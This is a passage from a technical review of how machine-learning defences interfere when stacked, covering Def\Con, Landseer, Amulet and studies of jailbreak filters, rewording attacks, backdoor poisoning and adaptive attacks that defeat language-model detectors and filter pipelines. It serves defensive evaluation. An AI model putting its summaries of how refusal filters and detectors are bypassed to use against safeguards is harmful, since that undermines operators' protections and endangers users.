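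4. Does the later defence reduce that weakness, either by design or as a side effect? If so, predict a conflict. If not, predict that the pair is compatible.

For example, a model owner might use a backdoor watermark and then adversarial training. The owner adds the watermark to the data before training, so the two defences act at different stages and the tester moves to question 3. The watermark relies on a backdoor, and Duddu and colleagues list the reduction of backdoors as a side effect of adversarial training. The answer to question 4 is therefore yes, and Def\Con predicts a conflict.

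Szyller and Asokan found a conflict between watermarking and adversarial training, so the prediction was correct. But the reasoning behind it doesn't match their measurements, in which the watermark survived and the adversarial training became less effective. An owner who followed the prediction and cared only about the watermark would have rejected a combination that worked for them. An owner worried about evasion would have been right to reject it, but might have checked the wrong defence.

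Adversarial training is compatible with dataset inference when applied before it. The two defences again act at different stages, because dataset inference examines the finished model. Adversarial training doesn't rely on a weakness, so the procedure stops at question 3 and predicts no conflict, which agrees with the experiments.

Question 3 covers only the earlier defence, so Def\Con can miss a conflict when the later defence relies on a weakness that the earlier one removes. For example, some fingerprinting methods identify a copied model by using altered inputs that fool both the original and the copy. Duddu and colleagues cite work showing that adversarial training makes one such method ineffective, but Def\Con would predict that the two are compatible when adversarial training comes first.

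### Three or more defences

Def\Con checks a larger set of defences pair by pair. If each defence acts at a different stage, their order is fixed, and the tester runs every pair through the procedure. The tester rejects the whole set if the procedure predicts a conflict in any pair.

If several defences act at the same stage, the tester also has to find an order that works. Three defences A, B and C can run in six orders. The tester checks each neighbouring pair in an order and discards the order if any pair conflicts. If A followed by B conflicts, the tester can discard both ABC and CAB without further checks. Once an order passes, the tester treats the ordered group as a single defence and compares it with the defences at the next stage.

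Duddu and colleagues report results for six sets of three defences as illustrations. They built the sets from pairs that had already worked together, so the results cannot show how often three defences fail when every pair is compatible. Some of the figures also need checking. Two sets with different poisoning defences have identical FashionMNIST results to two decimal places, probably because of a copying error. In another set, the method that explains the model's decisions has an error of 0.96, compared with 0.12 when used alone.

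### How accurate the predictions are

Duddu and colleagues compared Def\Con with the simpler rule of combining defences from different stages. They scored each method by balanced accuracy, which averages its accuracy on compatible pairs and its accuracy on conflicting pairs. A method therefore cannot score well just by predicting that every pair is compatible.

Earlier research had already provided results for eight pairs of defences. Duddu and colleagues tested 30 others on FashionMNIST and on UTKFace, a set of face photographs that the model sorts by age. They counted a pair as conflicting if either defence performed worse in combination than alone on either dataset.

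| Test | Method | Compatible pairs predicted correctly | Conflicting pairs predicted correctly | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 known pairs | Def\Con | 4 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 90% |
| 8 known pairs | Different stages | 4 of 5 | 0 of 3 | 40% |
| 30 new pairs | Def\Con | 23 of 23 | 5 of 7 | 86% |
| 30 new pairs | Different stages | 16 of 22 | 0 of 8 | 36% |

The totals for the new pairs differ because Def\Con's 86% was calculated after Duddu and colleagues adjusted the settings of conflicting defences, which resolved one conflict that Def\Con had failed to predict. Before the adjustment, Def\Con scored 81%, with 27 of 30 predictions correct. Aalto University's *Deployment Concerns for ML Systems* (2026) gives this count in its summary. Rescoring the simpler rule in the same way would raise its score only to 37%.

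Def\Con is clearly better than the rule about stages, which identified no conflicts. But most of the new pairs were compatible, so a tester who assumed they all were would have been right 22 times out of 30 before the adjustment. Def\Con's advantage over that assumption is that it caught five conflicts.

All five involved a backdoor watermark followed by a defence against poisoning. The three conflicts it identified among the known pairs also involved planted watermarks. Its record is therefore good for conflicts involving watermarks, but there is little evidence of how well it predicts other kinds.

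The experiments barely tested overwriting. Duddu and colleagues left out ten pairs in which both defences act during training, because combining them would have required non-standard methods. In every remaining pair whose defences act at the same stage, the later defence made only local changes or none, so the experiments never tested a prediction of conflict from question 2.

In one case, Def\Con wrongly predicted that adversarial training was compatible with pruning the finished model to remove backdoors. Adversarial training let a FashionMNIST classifier label 77% of altered images correctly, but pruning cut this to 46%. On UTKFace, the figure fell from 37% to zero. Duddu and colleagues suspect that the two defences compete for the same parameters. Pruning seems to overwrite the earlier defence, which Def\Con missed because it considers overwriting only between defences applied at the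 same stage.

The 90% score on known pairs is weaker evidence than the 86%, because Duddu and colleagues used earlier results of this kind to refine the procedure. The 90% also depends on a doubtful label. One known pair produces private training data and fair training data, and Def\Con predicts its outcome correctly only because it treats these changes as local, although the paper classes them as global elsewhere. If they were labelled global, the prediction would be wrong and the score would fall to 80%.

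A tester can still use Def\Con to decide which pairs of defences to test first. If it predicts that a watermark will conflict with a backdoor defence, that pair deserves an early test, but a prediction of compatibility is a poor reason to skip testing. Landseer, the framework from Sharma and colleagues, can run every combination of a chosen set of defences and identify where they interfere.

### Accuracy on ordinary inputs

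Def\Con predicts whether defences remain effective, but not whether the model remains useful. Private training alone reduced the accuracy of Szyller and Asokan's CIFAR-10 classifier from 92% to 38%. Adding radioactive data reduced it to 35%, but the pair still passed because Szyller and Asokan compared its accuracy with that of models that used only one defence. Few owners would deploy a classifier that is wrong about two-thirds of the time, though better methods of private training exist. The tester also needs to compare the combination with the undefended model.

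### Graph data

Nearly all of Def\Con's evidence comes from image classifiers. When Duddu and colleagues tried a dataset of census records, only four of their eleven defences could be used on it. These gave two pairs to test, and both matched the predictions.

*The Defender's Dilemma* (Sazonov, Lukyanov and Meleshin, 2024) studied models that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations or products linked by purchases. It combined a filter against poisoning, which deletes suspicious links before training, with one of two training-time defences against evasion.

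They warn in their abstract that combining defences can make the model completely ineffective, but their experiments support a narrower conclusion. Without an attack, the combinations did no particular harm and sometimes improved accuracy. Under attack, accuracy fell well below what the model achieved with only the defence designed for that attack. In the worst cases, adding a second defence removed the protection the first had provided.

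Sazonov and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for the filter and adversarial training. Suppose a graph has E links and an attacker can change a share ε of them. Adversarial training prepares the model by making changes of the same kind. If the filter has already deleted a share m of the links, however, training can practise on only ε(1 − m)E changes, while the attacker can make εE. On their assumptions, the correlation between the change in the number of links during training and during the attack is

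r = √(1 − m).

Sazonov and colleagues' citation dataset has 10,556 links, so an attacker who could change 5% of them could make about 527 changes. If the filter deleted 20% of the links, the practice attacks used in training would make about 422 changes, and the correlation would be 0.89. The proof shows that the practice attacks become less like the real ones, but not how much protection the model loses. It covers only attacks on links, not on the information attached to each node. Sazonov and colleagues suggest allowing larger changes during training to compensate, but they didn't test this.

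Def\Con would predict no conflict here, because the filter doesn't rely on a weakness. The conflict arises because the filter changes the data used for adversarial training, which is neither of the two causes Def\Con checks for.

### Language models

Companies often update a language model's defences in sequence, for example adding safety training and later making the model forget certain personal data. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses at Odds*, tested such sequences using six defences, two each for safety, privacy and fairness. They applied every ordered pair of defences with different aims to six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, for 144 combinations.

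They measured how much of the first defence's benefit the second one reversed:

regression rate = (risk after both defences − risk after the first) ÷ (risk before any defence − risk after the first).

A rate of 1 means the second defence removed all of the first one's benefit, and a negative rate means it increased that benefit. On the smallest Llama model, one method of forgetting raised the share of harmful prompts that succeeded from 46.7% to 51.0%, which reversed 23% of the improvement from safety training.

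In 57 of the 144 combinations, the second defence achieved its own aim but weakened the first. This count includes very small effects, but in 31 of the 57 the loss exceeded a tenth of the original benefit. The most consistent problem came from applying a form of adversarial training after a fairness defence, which reversed between 19% and 72% of the fairness gain in all 12 cases. Meng and colleagues trained each combination only once, so some of the smaller effects could be chance.

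These results provide the test of overwriting that the Def\Con experiments lacked. All six defences alter the finished model's parameters, so question 2 would lead us to expect a conflict in all 144 combinations, but Meng and colleagues found conflicts in 40% of them. A second global change can overwrite the first, but often leaves it intact or even reinforces it.

The order of the defences and the choice of model both affected the result. On the smallest Llama model, a different method of forgetting reversed 31% of the benefit of safety training when it was applied second. In the opposite order, safety training slightly improved the forgetting. One pair of defences reversed 70% of the safety benefit on a small Gemma model but increased the benefit on a larger one. Def\Con would give the same prediction for both because it doesn't take the model into account.

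To learn why some defences conflict, Meng and colleagues examined the models' internal activations in 11 combinations. In all eight where the first defence became less effective, the second had shifted the activations in the opposite direction to the first. In the other three, both defences had shifted them in the same direction. The researchers then retrained six conflicting pairs with a penalty for opposing shifts. None of the six then showed any loss of the first defence's benefit, and the second defence kept at least 96.9% of its own. Only a company that can train its model and read the activations could use this penalty.

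## Running many defence combinations on the same model

A tester who doesn't trust a prediction can build the combination and measure it. Sharma and colleagues designed Landseer to do this for many combinations, keeping the data and model design the same throughout. They used CIFAR-10, a set of pictures of animals and vehicles, and ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier. Their defences gave more than 700 combinations. Before running any combinations, they had to get other researchers' defences working, and most of the defences dropped out at that stage.

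### How many published defences still work

Sharma and colleagues started with 35 papers. Where the code was public, they first tried to reproduce the published results with the original code and data, accepting a difference of up to 3%. They also tried to replicate each defence, which means getting consistent results with different data or modified code.

Their text and their inventory of papers give slightly different counts.

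| Outcome | Text | Inventory |
|---|---|---|
| No public code | 11 | 12 |
| Made only for tabular data | 4 | 4 |
| Code failed, or results did not carry over | 6 | 7 |
| Replicated | 14 | 14 |
| Total | 35 | 37 |

Both routes lead to 14 defences. The text describes all 14 as reproducible and replicable, but according to the inventory two were replicable but not reproducible. One was a form of adversarial training whose original code needed an obsolete version of the software that runs programs on graphics cards. The other was private training, which failed on ResNet-18 but worked on ResNet-20.

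Sharma and colleagues integrated 11 of the 14 defences, going by the labels that the inventory assigns for use in experiments. Two of the remaining three were adversarial training methods built on a software framework that was incompatible with the other tools. The researchers packaged the third, which watermarks the model's predictions, but it has no label and appears in none of the combinations they report.

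Fourteen out of 35 is 40%, or 45% without the four papers that Sharma and colleagues rejected only for using tabular data. They compare their figure with the roughly 20% that Olszewski and colleagues found in a 2023 study of machine-learning papers at leading security conferences. A tester who plans to combine five published defences should therefore expect to drop some before the first run. The ones left may not be the strongest, since they remain because their code is usable.

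### Building the combinations

Landseer runs each defence in a container, a package that holds a program and the software it needs. Before combining two defences, it checks that the second can use the first's output. One poisoning filter, for example, produced only a list of zeros and ones marking the suspicious records, so the researchers added a step that deletes the marked records and passes on the cleaned dataset.

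Landseer then generates every valid combination of defences, including different orders within a stage. Two defences that act before training give five options: neither, either one alone, or both in either order. With three options during training and five after it, there would be 5 × 3 × 5 = 75 combinations.

Many of the combinations share their early steps. Landseer gives each step an identifier calculated from the defence, its settings and its inputs, and reuses the stored result if an identical step has already run. The 75 combinations in this example need only 15 trained models, one for each pairing of a data option with a training option.

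Reuse also affects how far we can trust a comparison. Two combinations that differ only in the defences applied after training start from the same trained model, so random variation in training can't explain a difference in their results. If they differ in a filter that runs before training, Landseer has to train two models, which would differ a little even if the filter did nothing.

Sharma and colleagues kept the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters during training) from each defence's original paper. If two defences use different optimisers and the combination performs worse, they count that as interference. Some of the conflicts they found might therefore disappear if someone retuned the training.

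### Tracing a loss to the smallest combination

When a large combination performs badly, the tester needs to know which defences are responsible. For each defence, Landseer compares every combination that contains it with the same combination without it. The invented figures below illustrate this for pruning, using accuracy on altered images.

| Other defences in place | Without pruning | With pruning |
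|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% |
| Poisoning filter | 5% | 5% |
| Adversarial training | 70% | 45% |
| Poisoning filter and adversarial training | 70% | 44% |

Landseer starts with the largest combination, in the bottom row, where pruning causes a 26-point loss. It then checks the smaller combinations contained in that one. The loss remains without the filter but disappears without adversarial training, so Landseer reports the combination of adversarial training and pruning as the source.

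This search moves to a smaller combination only if the larger one shows a change. If a third defence offset the damage in every larger combination, the search would never reach the conflicting pair. The tester would still have the results for that pair, so they could find the conflict by checking all the pairs directly.

Sharma and colleagues treat a change of less than 2% as negligible, 2% to 5% as moderate and more than 5% as severe, and they count improvements as interference too. The 2% threshold is hard to defend. When they reproduced the original papers, they allowed a difference of 3% because results typically vary by that much from run to run, so a "moderate" change could easily be due to chance.

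Some defences vary far more than that. When Duddu and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier of face photographs to remove a backdoor, the backdoor still worked on an average of 57% of images, with a standard deviation of 38 points over five runs. A 5% threshold means little for such a defence unless the tester averages many runs. Landseer can repeat a combination with different random seeds, but the published tables give only the direction and rough size of each change.

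### Pairwise, ordering and global interference

Pairwise interference occurs when two defences score differently together than apart. Sharma and colleagues found a favourable case, in which applying a poisoning filter before adversarial training improved both defences' scores by more than 5%.

Ordering interference appears only when defences run in a particular sequence. A poisoning filter and a backdoor watermark both act on the training data, and with no other defence they worked equally well in either order. When adversarial training followed them, filtering before watermarking gave a watermark score more than 5% better than the reverse order, with no change in the filter's score. A likely reason is that a filter running second deletes some of the watermarked images because they look odd. The watermark might survive that loss alone, but not combined with adversarial training.

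Global interference means that a defence affects the others whenever it is present. Watermarks and filters applied before training, adversarial training and private training interfered in more than 95% of their combinations. Sharma and colleagues suggest that defences applied later may combine better. They may be right, but adding an early defence always means training a new model, and with a 2% threshold on several scores, chance alone could produce many of these cases of interference.

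Another reason for caution is that adding either fingerprinting or explanations of the model's decisions to a set of five defences appeared to improve resistance to evasion by more than 5%. Duddu and colleagues point out that neither method changes the model. It is hard to see how explaining a model's decisions could make it harder to fool, so the improvement seems more likely to come from noise or a measurement fault.

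### Agreement with earlier results

Sharma and colleagues compared their verdicts on 15 pairs of defences with earlier predictions and experiments. Their verdicts matched all the cited work for 12 pairs and contradicted it for two. For the remaining pair, adversarial training with fingerprinting, their verdict agreed with one earlier source and contradicted two.

The matches include adversarial training followed by pruning, the conflict that Def\Con missed. Landseer found this conflict with a different pruning method and dataset, so it is less likely to be specific to one setup.

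Two studies can both find that a pair of defences conflicts but differ on what went wrong. Sharma and colleagues confirm that backdoor watermarks conflict with adversarial training, and they cite Szyller and Asokan for the claim that adversarial training suppresses the watermark. In Szyller and Asokan's experiments, however, the protection against evasion suffered.

### Adversarial training and fingerprinting

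The main dispute is about dataset inference, a fingerprinting method. It relies on the fact that a model's training records tend to lie further from the boundaries between classes than records it has never seen. The owner estimates this distance by adding increasing random noise to a record until the suspect model changes its answer. A statistical test then compares the distances for the owner's private records with those for public ones.

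Adversarial training changes a model's decision boundaries, so it could conflict with fingerprinting. Szyller and Asokan found no conflict, but Sharma and colleagues found one using the same fingerprinting method. The two teams used different forms of adversarial training, which might explain why their results differ.

Sharma and colleagues also object that Szyller and Asokan reported a score for fingerprinting but not for adversarial training. This objection is weak because dataset inference does not change the model, so the model's accuracy on altered inputs should be the same with or without it.

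The required level of proof also differed between studies. The test gives a p-value, the probability of evidence at least this strong if the suspect model were innocent. Duddu and colleagues required a p-value below 0.05, Sharma and colleagues below 0.01, and Szyller and Asokan below 0.001. A p-value of 0.02 would count as a success in the first study and a failure in the other two. These differences can't explain the dispute, because Szyller and Asokan had the strictest limit and still found no conflict.

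The result also depends on whose model receives the adversarial training. Szyller and Asokan applied it to the owner's model, while Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, applied it to the thief's. A thief who used adversarial training on the stolen dataset escaped detection, but the resulting model was about 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate. An owner relying on dataset inference as a fingerprint should test both situations, along with independently trained models, which the method sometimes flags as stolen.

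The earlier source by Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum that supports Landseer's verdict studied a fingerprint made of altered inputs, not dataset inference. That fingerprint's failure under adversarial training is therefore poor evidence about dataset inference.

### How the setup can reverse a verdict

Duddu and colleagues counted adversarial training and explanations as compatible, but Sharma and colleagues found that the explanations got worse when the two were combined. Duddu and colleagues' measurements were mixed. With adversarial training, the error in the explanations rose from 0.12 to 0.22 on pictures of clothes but fell from 0.59 to 0.15 on faces. Their rule treats a loss on either dataset as a conflict, so the "compatible" label is questionable. Sharma and colleagues used a third dataset, a different model and a different explanation method, and any of these could have affected the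 result.

The third disagreement is over private training and dataset inference, where again only Sharma and colleagues found a conflict. They say it is unclear which model Szyller and Asokan used with which dataset, but Szyller and Asokan do list ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10, the same pairing as in Landseer. The strength of the privacy protection is a more important difference. Private training limits how much one person's record can change the result:

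P(result with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it) + δ,

where δ is a very small allowance and a lower ε means stronger privacy. Szyller and Asokan set ε to 3, which allows a factor of about 20. Sharma and colleagues set it to 50, which allows a factor of about 5 × 10²¹. A guarantee that loose is worthless in practice, although the added noise may still hinder real attacks. Their results for "private training" therefore tell us little about a hospital that needs a strong guarantee.

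The choice of metric can determine the result before any test is run. Duddu and colleagues scored private training by ε, which no defence applied afterwards can change, so this metric could never show a later defence weakening private training. Sharma and colleagues instead measured how well membership inference attacks worked. Dataset inference also creates a privacy risk that neither metric measures, because the owner has to send private training records to the suspect model to check it.

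The judgement also depends on the threshold used. Sharma and colleagues would call a drop in a watermark's accuracy from 97% to 90% severe, but it is well within Szyller and Asokan's 30-point allowance.

An owner may be able to avoid a conflict by using a defence that acts at another stage. Landseer's results include three such cases.

| Conflicting pair | Alternative pair | Result of the alternative |
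|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training and pruning | Adversarial training and a poisoning filter | Both scores improved by more than 5% |
| Watermark and pruning | Watermark and a poisoning filter | No change in either score |
| Fingerprint and adversarial training | Fingerprint and an input cleaner | No change in either score |

The input cleaner is a separate network that tries to remove an attacker's alterations from an image before the classifier processes it. Each alternative differs in both technique and stage, so we can't tell which change made the difference. More seriously, an owner who switched to a data filter or input processing might avoid the conflict only by accepting a weaker defence. Duddu and colleagues left both out of their experiments because earlier research had shown that such defences are not robust.

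### Measuring side effects with Amulet

The *Amulet* library measures how a defence against one risk affects other risks, such as how a privacy defence affects the risk of poisoning. It covers eight risks to security, privacy and fairness, and supplies attacks, defences and metrics that work together, though not every risk has all three. It can't yet apply several training-time defences to the same model, so it can't replace Landseer for testing combinations.

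One of its experiments used Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with about three billion parameters, fine-tuned to judge whether a sentence is positive or negative. An attacker had planted a backdoor by adding a trigger word to some of the 67,349 training sentences. The table shows how often the trigger then produced the attacker's chosen answer, averaged over five runs.

| Poisoned sentences | Ordinary training | Private training, ε = 8 | Private training, ε = 1 |
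|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

Private training almost eliminated the backdoor when the attacker had poisoned 67 sentences, but did almost nothing against 3,367. It limits the influence of each record, so a large group of records that share an association can still teach it to the model. A tester who tried only one of these amounts could have concluded either that private training stops backdoors or that it is useless against them. The stronger setting reduced ordinary accuracy by up to 7.6 percentage points, compared with 2.0 points for the weaker one.

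The theory behind this effect guarantees much less protection than the experiment found. An attacker has to change at least (1/ε) ln τ records to make the quantity they want to minimise τ times smaller. With ε = 1, a thousandfold reduction takes at least seven records, so the guarantee alone would offer little protection against an attacker who changes 67. The protection found at that level is an experimental result for one attack on one model.

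The experiment may also bear on backdoor watermarks. In Szyller and Asokan's experiments, private training destroyed a watermark of only 100 images, about 0.2% of the training data. The watermarks used by Duddu and colleagues and by Sharma and colleagues covered 10% of the training data. If image classifiers behave like this language model, a watermark that large might survive private training, and the conflict between the two defences would depend on how many records the owner marks. None of these studies tested that.

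### The assumption about combined threats

Landseer scores each combination of defences with a separate measure for each threat. Sharma and colleagues explicitly assume that combining threats creates no new class of attack. This lets them reuse existing attacks and metrics, but it also means that good scores on every measure are no evidence of safety against an attacker who combines methods, for example by poisoning the training data to make later evasion easier.

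## Choosing attacks that test the whole stack

A standard set of attacks can leave out attackers who combine methods, reword a known attack, use a kind of attack the developers never considered, or study the stack and design an attack to beat it. Which of these attackers a test result covers depends on the attacks chosen.

### Four kinds of attack evidence

| Attacks used | What a low success rate supports | What remains open |
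|---|---|---|
| Fixed attack set | The stack stops these known attacks | Any change to them |
| Rewordings of the fixed set | The protection doesn't depend on exact wording | Attacks that exploit another weakness |
| A family held out from tuning | The protection extends to a kind of attack the developers didn't use | Kinds unlike the held-out one |
| Adaptive attacks on the assembled stack | These testers, with this budget, found no reliable way through | More skilled or better-funded attackers |

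A fixed attack set is easy to run and to repeat after an update. Every control arm faces the same inputs, so the tester can compare arms directly. But the results are weak evidence about real attackers. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls resistance to attacks of this kind "necessary but not sufficient".

A family is a group of attacks that exploit the same weakness. To hold one out, the developers train their filters and set their thresholds without it, and the tester then attacks the stack with it. Block rates vary between families, so a single held-out family may be easy to block. Holding out each family in turn is more informative, but with five families the developers would have to tune the stack five times. A company that buys a filter may not know what the vendor trained it on, so attacks written privately for the test are a safer choice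 than a public collection.

### Which defence stops which risk

The software security project OWASP publishes a list of the ten most critical risks for applications built on language models. In June 2026, *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* took five of these risks and tested which defences remove each one.

The targets were four small programs that imitated a chatbot:

- One had no defences and leaked its secrets by design.
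- One had only a refusal filter, which rejects prompts that match any of eight patterns.
- One had only usage limits: a cap on the length of answers, a single permitted model, and at most five requests per second from one address.
- One had the full stack, which added a login for the chatbot's tools and a component that removes passwords and personal data.

A scanner sent a fixed set of 17 test prompts, or probes, chosen before the first run. One probe could produce several findings because the scanner tried it at several addresses. Ten repeats on each target gave identical counts.

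| Risk | Probes | No defences | Refusal filter only | Usage limits only | Full stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disclosure of sensitive data | 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Agents that can do too much | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Leak of the owner's standing instructions | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unlimited consumption | 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The column for usage limits is misleading. The study predicted that these limits would have no effect on jailbreaks, sensitive data or leaked instructions, yet all three counts fell to zero. The scanner sent its probes from one address in quick succession, and the target rejected many of them as excess traffic. An attacker who paused between requests would have avoided the limit. An owner who trusted the result might later raise the limit for heavy users and bring the leaks back.

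The study lists disclosure of sensitive data among the risks that usage limits prevent. By that reasoning, usage limits would also prevent jailbreaks, even though they don't examine what a prompt asks for. To keep the limits from affecting the results, a tester can send each attack in a fresh session, at a pace below the limit, and test fast traffic separately.

### What rewording changed

For a second experiment, the study collected 60 attack prompts and had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, write five rewordings of each. At first, the two targets with usage limits appeared to block 98% to 100% of everything. The cause was again the rate limit, because the test counted every request rejected as excess traffic as a blocked attack. Slower requests gave these results:

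| Defences and prompts | Originals blocked | Rewordings blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal filter, jailbreaks | 4 of 20 (20%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |
| Refusal filter, leaked instructions | 2 of 8 (25%) | 0 of 40 |
| Refusal filter, all five risks | 6 of 60 (10%) | 5 of 300 (2%) |
| Usage limits, all five risks | 0 of 60 | 0 of 300 |
| Full stack, all five risks | 6 of 60 (10%) | 5 of 300 (2%) |

The refusal filter removed every jailbreak finding in the first experiment, but here it blocked only four of the 20 jailbreak prompts in their original wording. Its eight patterns cover much the same ground as the first experiment's six jailbreak probes, so that experiment mostly confirmed that the filter catches the attacks its designer wrote it to catch.

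The further drop after rewording is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Eight prompts are very few, and the study's significance calculations wrongly count five rewordings of one prompt as five independent tests. The instructions to Gemini also favoured changes that a pattern-matching filter would miss. The study checked only 15 of the 300 rewordings by hand to confirm that they kept the original intent.

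The study also concludes that usage limits resist rewording. The limits blocked nothing in either column, so this experiment could not have shown a drop in their effectiveness. The conclusion is still reasonable, because a cap on requests applies regardless of their wording.

Another target was the real Gemini 2.5 Flash behind the full stack, and its block rates matched the filter's exactly. According to the study, Gemini's own safety training therefore added nothing measurable. But the test counted only the filter's stock refusal or an error code as a block, so it would have missed any refusal that Gemini worded differently.

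### Whether weak defences add up to a strong one

Research on image classifiers had already shown that combined defences can do well against known attacks but fail against attackers who know how the defences work. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) examined three combinations of weak defences. One compared a classifier's answers for an image and two simplified copies, and flagged the image if the answers differed too much. Its designers had reported 99.74% accuracy in telling attacked images from ordinary ones, in tests with attacks that took no account of the defence. He and colleagues then designed attacks with full knowledge of the defence, and these attacks succeeded on every image they tried.

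A combination might still be worthwhile if it forced the attacker to change images more visibly. On handwritten digits, defeating this combination took changes about 23% larger than defeating its stronger component alone. Another combination, of three separately designed detectors, raised the necessary change from 0.11 to 0.18 on the researchers' scale, which was still too small to notice. Attacks made against one of these detectors fooled each of the others between 18% and 96% of the time. He et al. started from only 100 images per dataset, which is enough to show that the combinations fail but not to rank them precisely.

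*ATHENA* (2020) argued, more hopefully, that although two or three ways of transforming an image rarely work against every kind of attack, a larger and more varied collection may contain defences that make up for each other's weaknesses.

Recent work on language models supports a pessimistic view of combined defences, at least when the attacker targets the stack itself. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) found that a pipeline of filters that had withstood conventional attacks often failed against an attack aimed at its structure.

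### From fixed attacks to adaptive ones

Carlini and colleagues advise testers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. The owner may keep a small secret, such as a random value, if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the system. The tester also has to stay within the stated threat model. Showing that a defence fails against an attacker outside that model can be useful, but it doesn't refute the owner's claim.

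A tester should search for failures instead of sampling inputs at random. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random trials have about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An attacker who searches deliberately may find one much sooner.

For image classifiers, part of this advice is now routine. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes AutoAttack, a group of four attacks, as a popular benchmark. AutoAttack has fixed settings and automatically checks that each attack has run to completion. It is a harder test than a fixed set of attack inputs because it creates new inputs for every model. But it isn't tailored to the defence under test, so it is a good starting point for an adaptive test but a poor replacement for one.

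Language-model testing had fallen behind by 2025. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. For two defences that add instructions or markers to the prompt, success rates were as low as 1% on a fixed benchmark but over 95% with the new attacks. Three of four separate detectors failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71%.

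One defence runs the model a second time on a harmless request and compares its actions in the two runs. Knowing about this check raised attackers' success rate from 76% to 95%.

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of cases, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded in every case. This suggests that a test of an important system should include people as well as programs. It doesn't show that one person is better than the software, because the comparison pools all the participants' efforts.

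The 90% figures apply to attackers with plenty of computing power, so they don't predict what a customer limited to 500 attempts could do. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers. Vassilev and colleagues similarly say that adversarial testing in general can close off enough routes that an attack is no longer worth the effort.

Most of the evidence from Nasr and colleagues concerns single defences. For a stack, the tester should run the adaptive attack against all the layers together, with only the feedback that the threat model allows. The tester should also adapt a separate attack to each control arm, with the same budget. If the tester reuses the full-stack attack after removing a layer, the attack may miss the new gap and make the removed layer look useless.

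Two checks can reveal a weak adaptive attack. If the success rate is still rising when the budget runs out, the result depends heavily on where the tester stopped. If the adaptive attack does worse than the fixed set, it is a poor attack, since a real attacker could use the fixed set instead.

### Training against several kinds of attack

Developers can also try to train a model to resist more kinds of change to its inputs. For images, they might train against small changes to many pixels and large changes to a few. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) found that models trained against several kinds of change resisted each kind less well than models trained against that kind alone. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) trained models on the most damaging change across all the kinds considered. With either approach,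 the computation needed for training grows in proportion to the number of kinds.

Vassilev and colleagues warn that adversarial training may become prohibitively expensive for models that accept several types of input, such as text and images, because the number of combinations grows.

Protection learned from known attacks may also fail against new ones. Nasr and colleagues found this weakness in three defences that train language models on such attacks. One allowed 2% of attacks on a fixed benchmark but failed 96% of the time against an adaptive attack, and another failed every time. Nasr and colleagues argue that meaningful protection has come only from training that keeps generating new attacks against the model as it learns, and that even this training protects only against the kinds of attack it uses.

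### Scoring every item against every attack

A pass mark that limits the success rate of the most successful attack is stricter than one that limits the average across attacks, but it can still be too lenient. Different attacks may succeed on different items, and an attacker who can try them all will use whichever one works on each item.

Suppose two attacks each succeed on 100 of 1,000 harmful requests. The share of requests exposed to at least one of them depends on the overlap:

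share exposed = p₁ + p₂ − p₁₂,

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates of the two attacks and p₁₂ is the share of requests on which both succeed.

| Requests on which both succeed | Requests on which at least one succeeds | Share exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10% |
| 50 | 150 | 15% |
| 0 | 200 | 20% |

Reporting "10% for each attack" hides the difference between these cases. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, recommends recording the best attack for each item before calculating the success rate, and calls this attack bundling. With more attacks, the gap between the individual and bundled rates can be much larger. If 100 attacks each beat a different one of 100 items, each attack has a success rate of 1%, but the bundled rate is 100%.

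Bundling attacks can also change which stack an owner should choose. Suppose three attacks each succeed on a different 8% of items against one stack, and all succeed on the same 12% against another. The first stack looks better if the owner compares only the most successful attack on each, at 8% versus 12%. But at least one attack succeeds on 24% of items against the first stack, compared with 12% against the second.

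In practice, different attacks may succeed on largely the same items. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* found that, on most images, its models resisted either every kind of change or none. The tester can check for this overlap only by recording the result of each attack on each item.

The bundled rate applies only if the attacker can try several attacks and keep the best, which may not be possible if the service bans suspicious accounts or the attacker has little time. The attempts across all attacks also have to fit within one budget. If the threat model allows 500 attempts per harmful request, a tester who gives each of two attacks 500 attempts has tested an attacker with twice the budget. Goodfellow adds that a model with random outputs may answer differently when the attacker reuses an input, so a single success may not be repeatable.

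The results of each attack still help to diagnose faults in a defence. If attacks that use a classifier's gradient fail but an attack that needs only its answers succeeds, the defence has probably hidden the gradient without fixing the weakness.

Even the bundled rate is an average over items. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that 90% accuracy under attack does not measure how vulnerable the weakest items are. It proposes searching for these items and measuring how little effort it takes to attack them and how common such failures are. The support assistant's owner would want to know, for example, if a 3% success rate came entirely from requests for customers' order records.

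### When one attack prepares another

Bundling treats attacks as alternatives, but one attack can also supply what another needs. In June 2026, Duddu and colleagues published a framework for predicting when this happens. They call such interactions collusion because the attackers may be different people who sell information or share costs. According to Aalto University, the group's earlier work, including Def\Con, assumed that attackers act independently.

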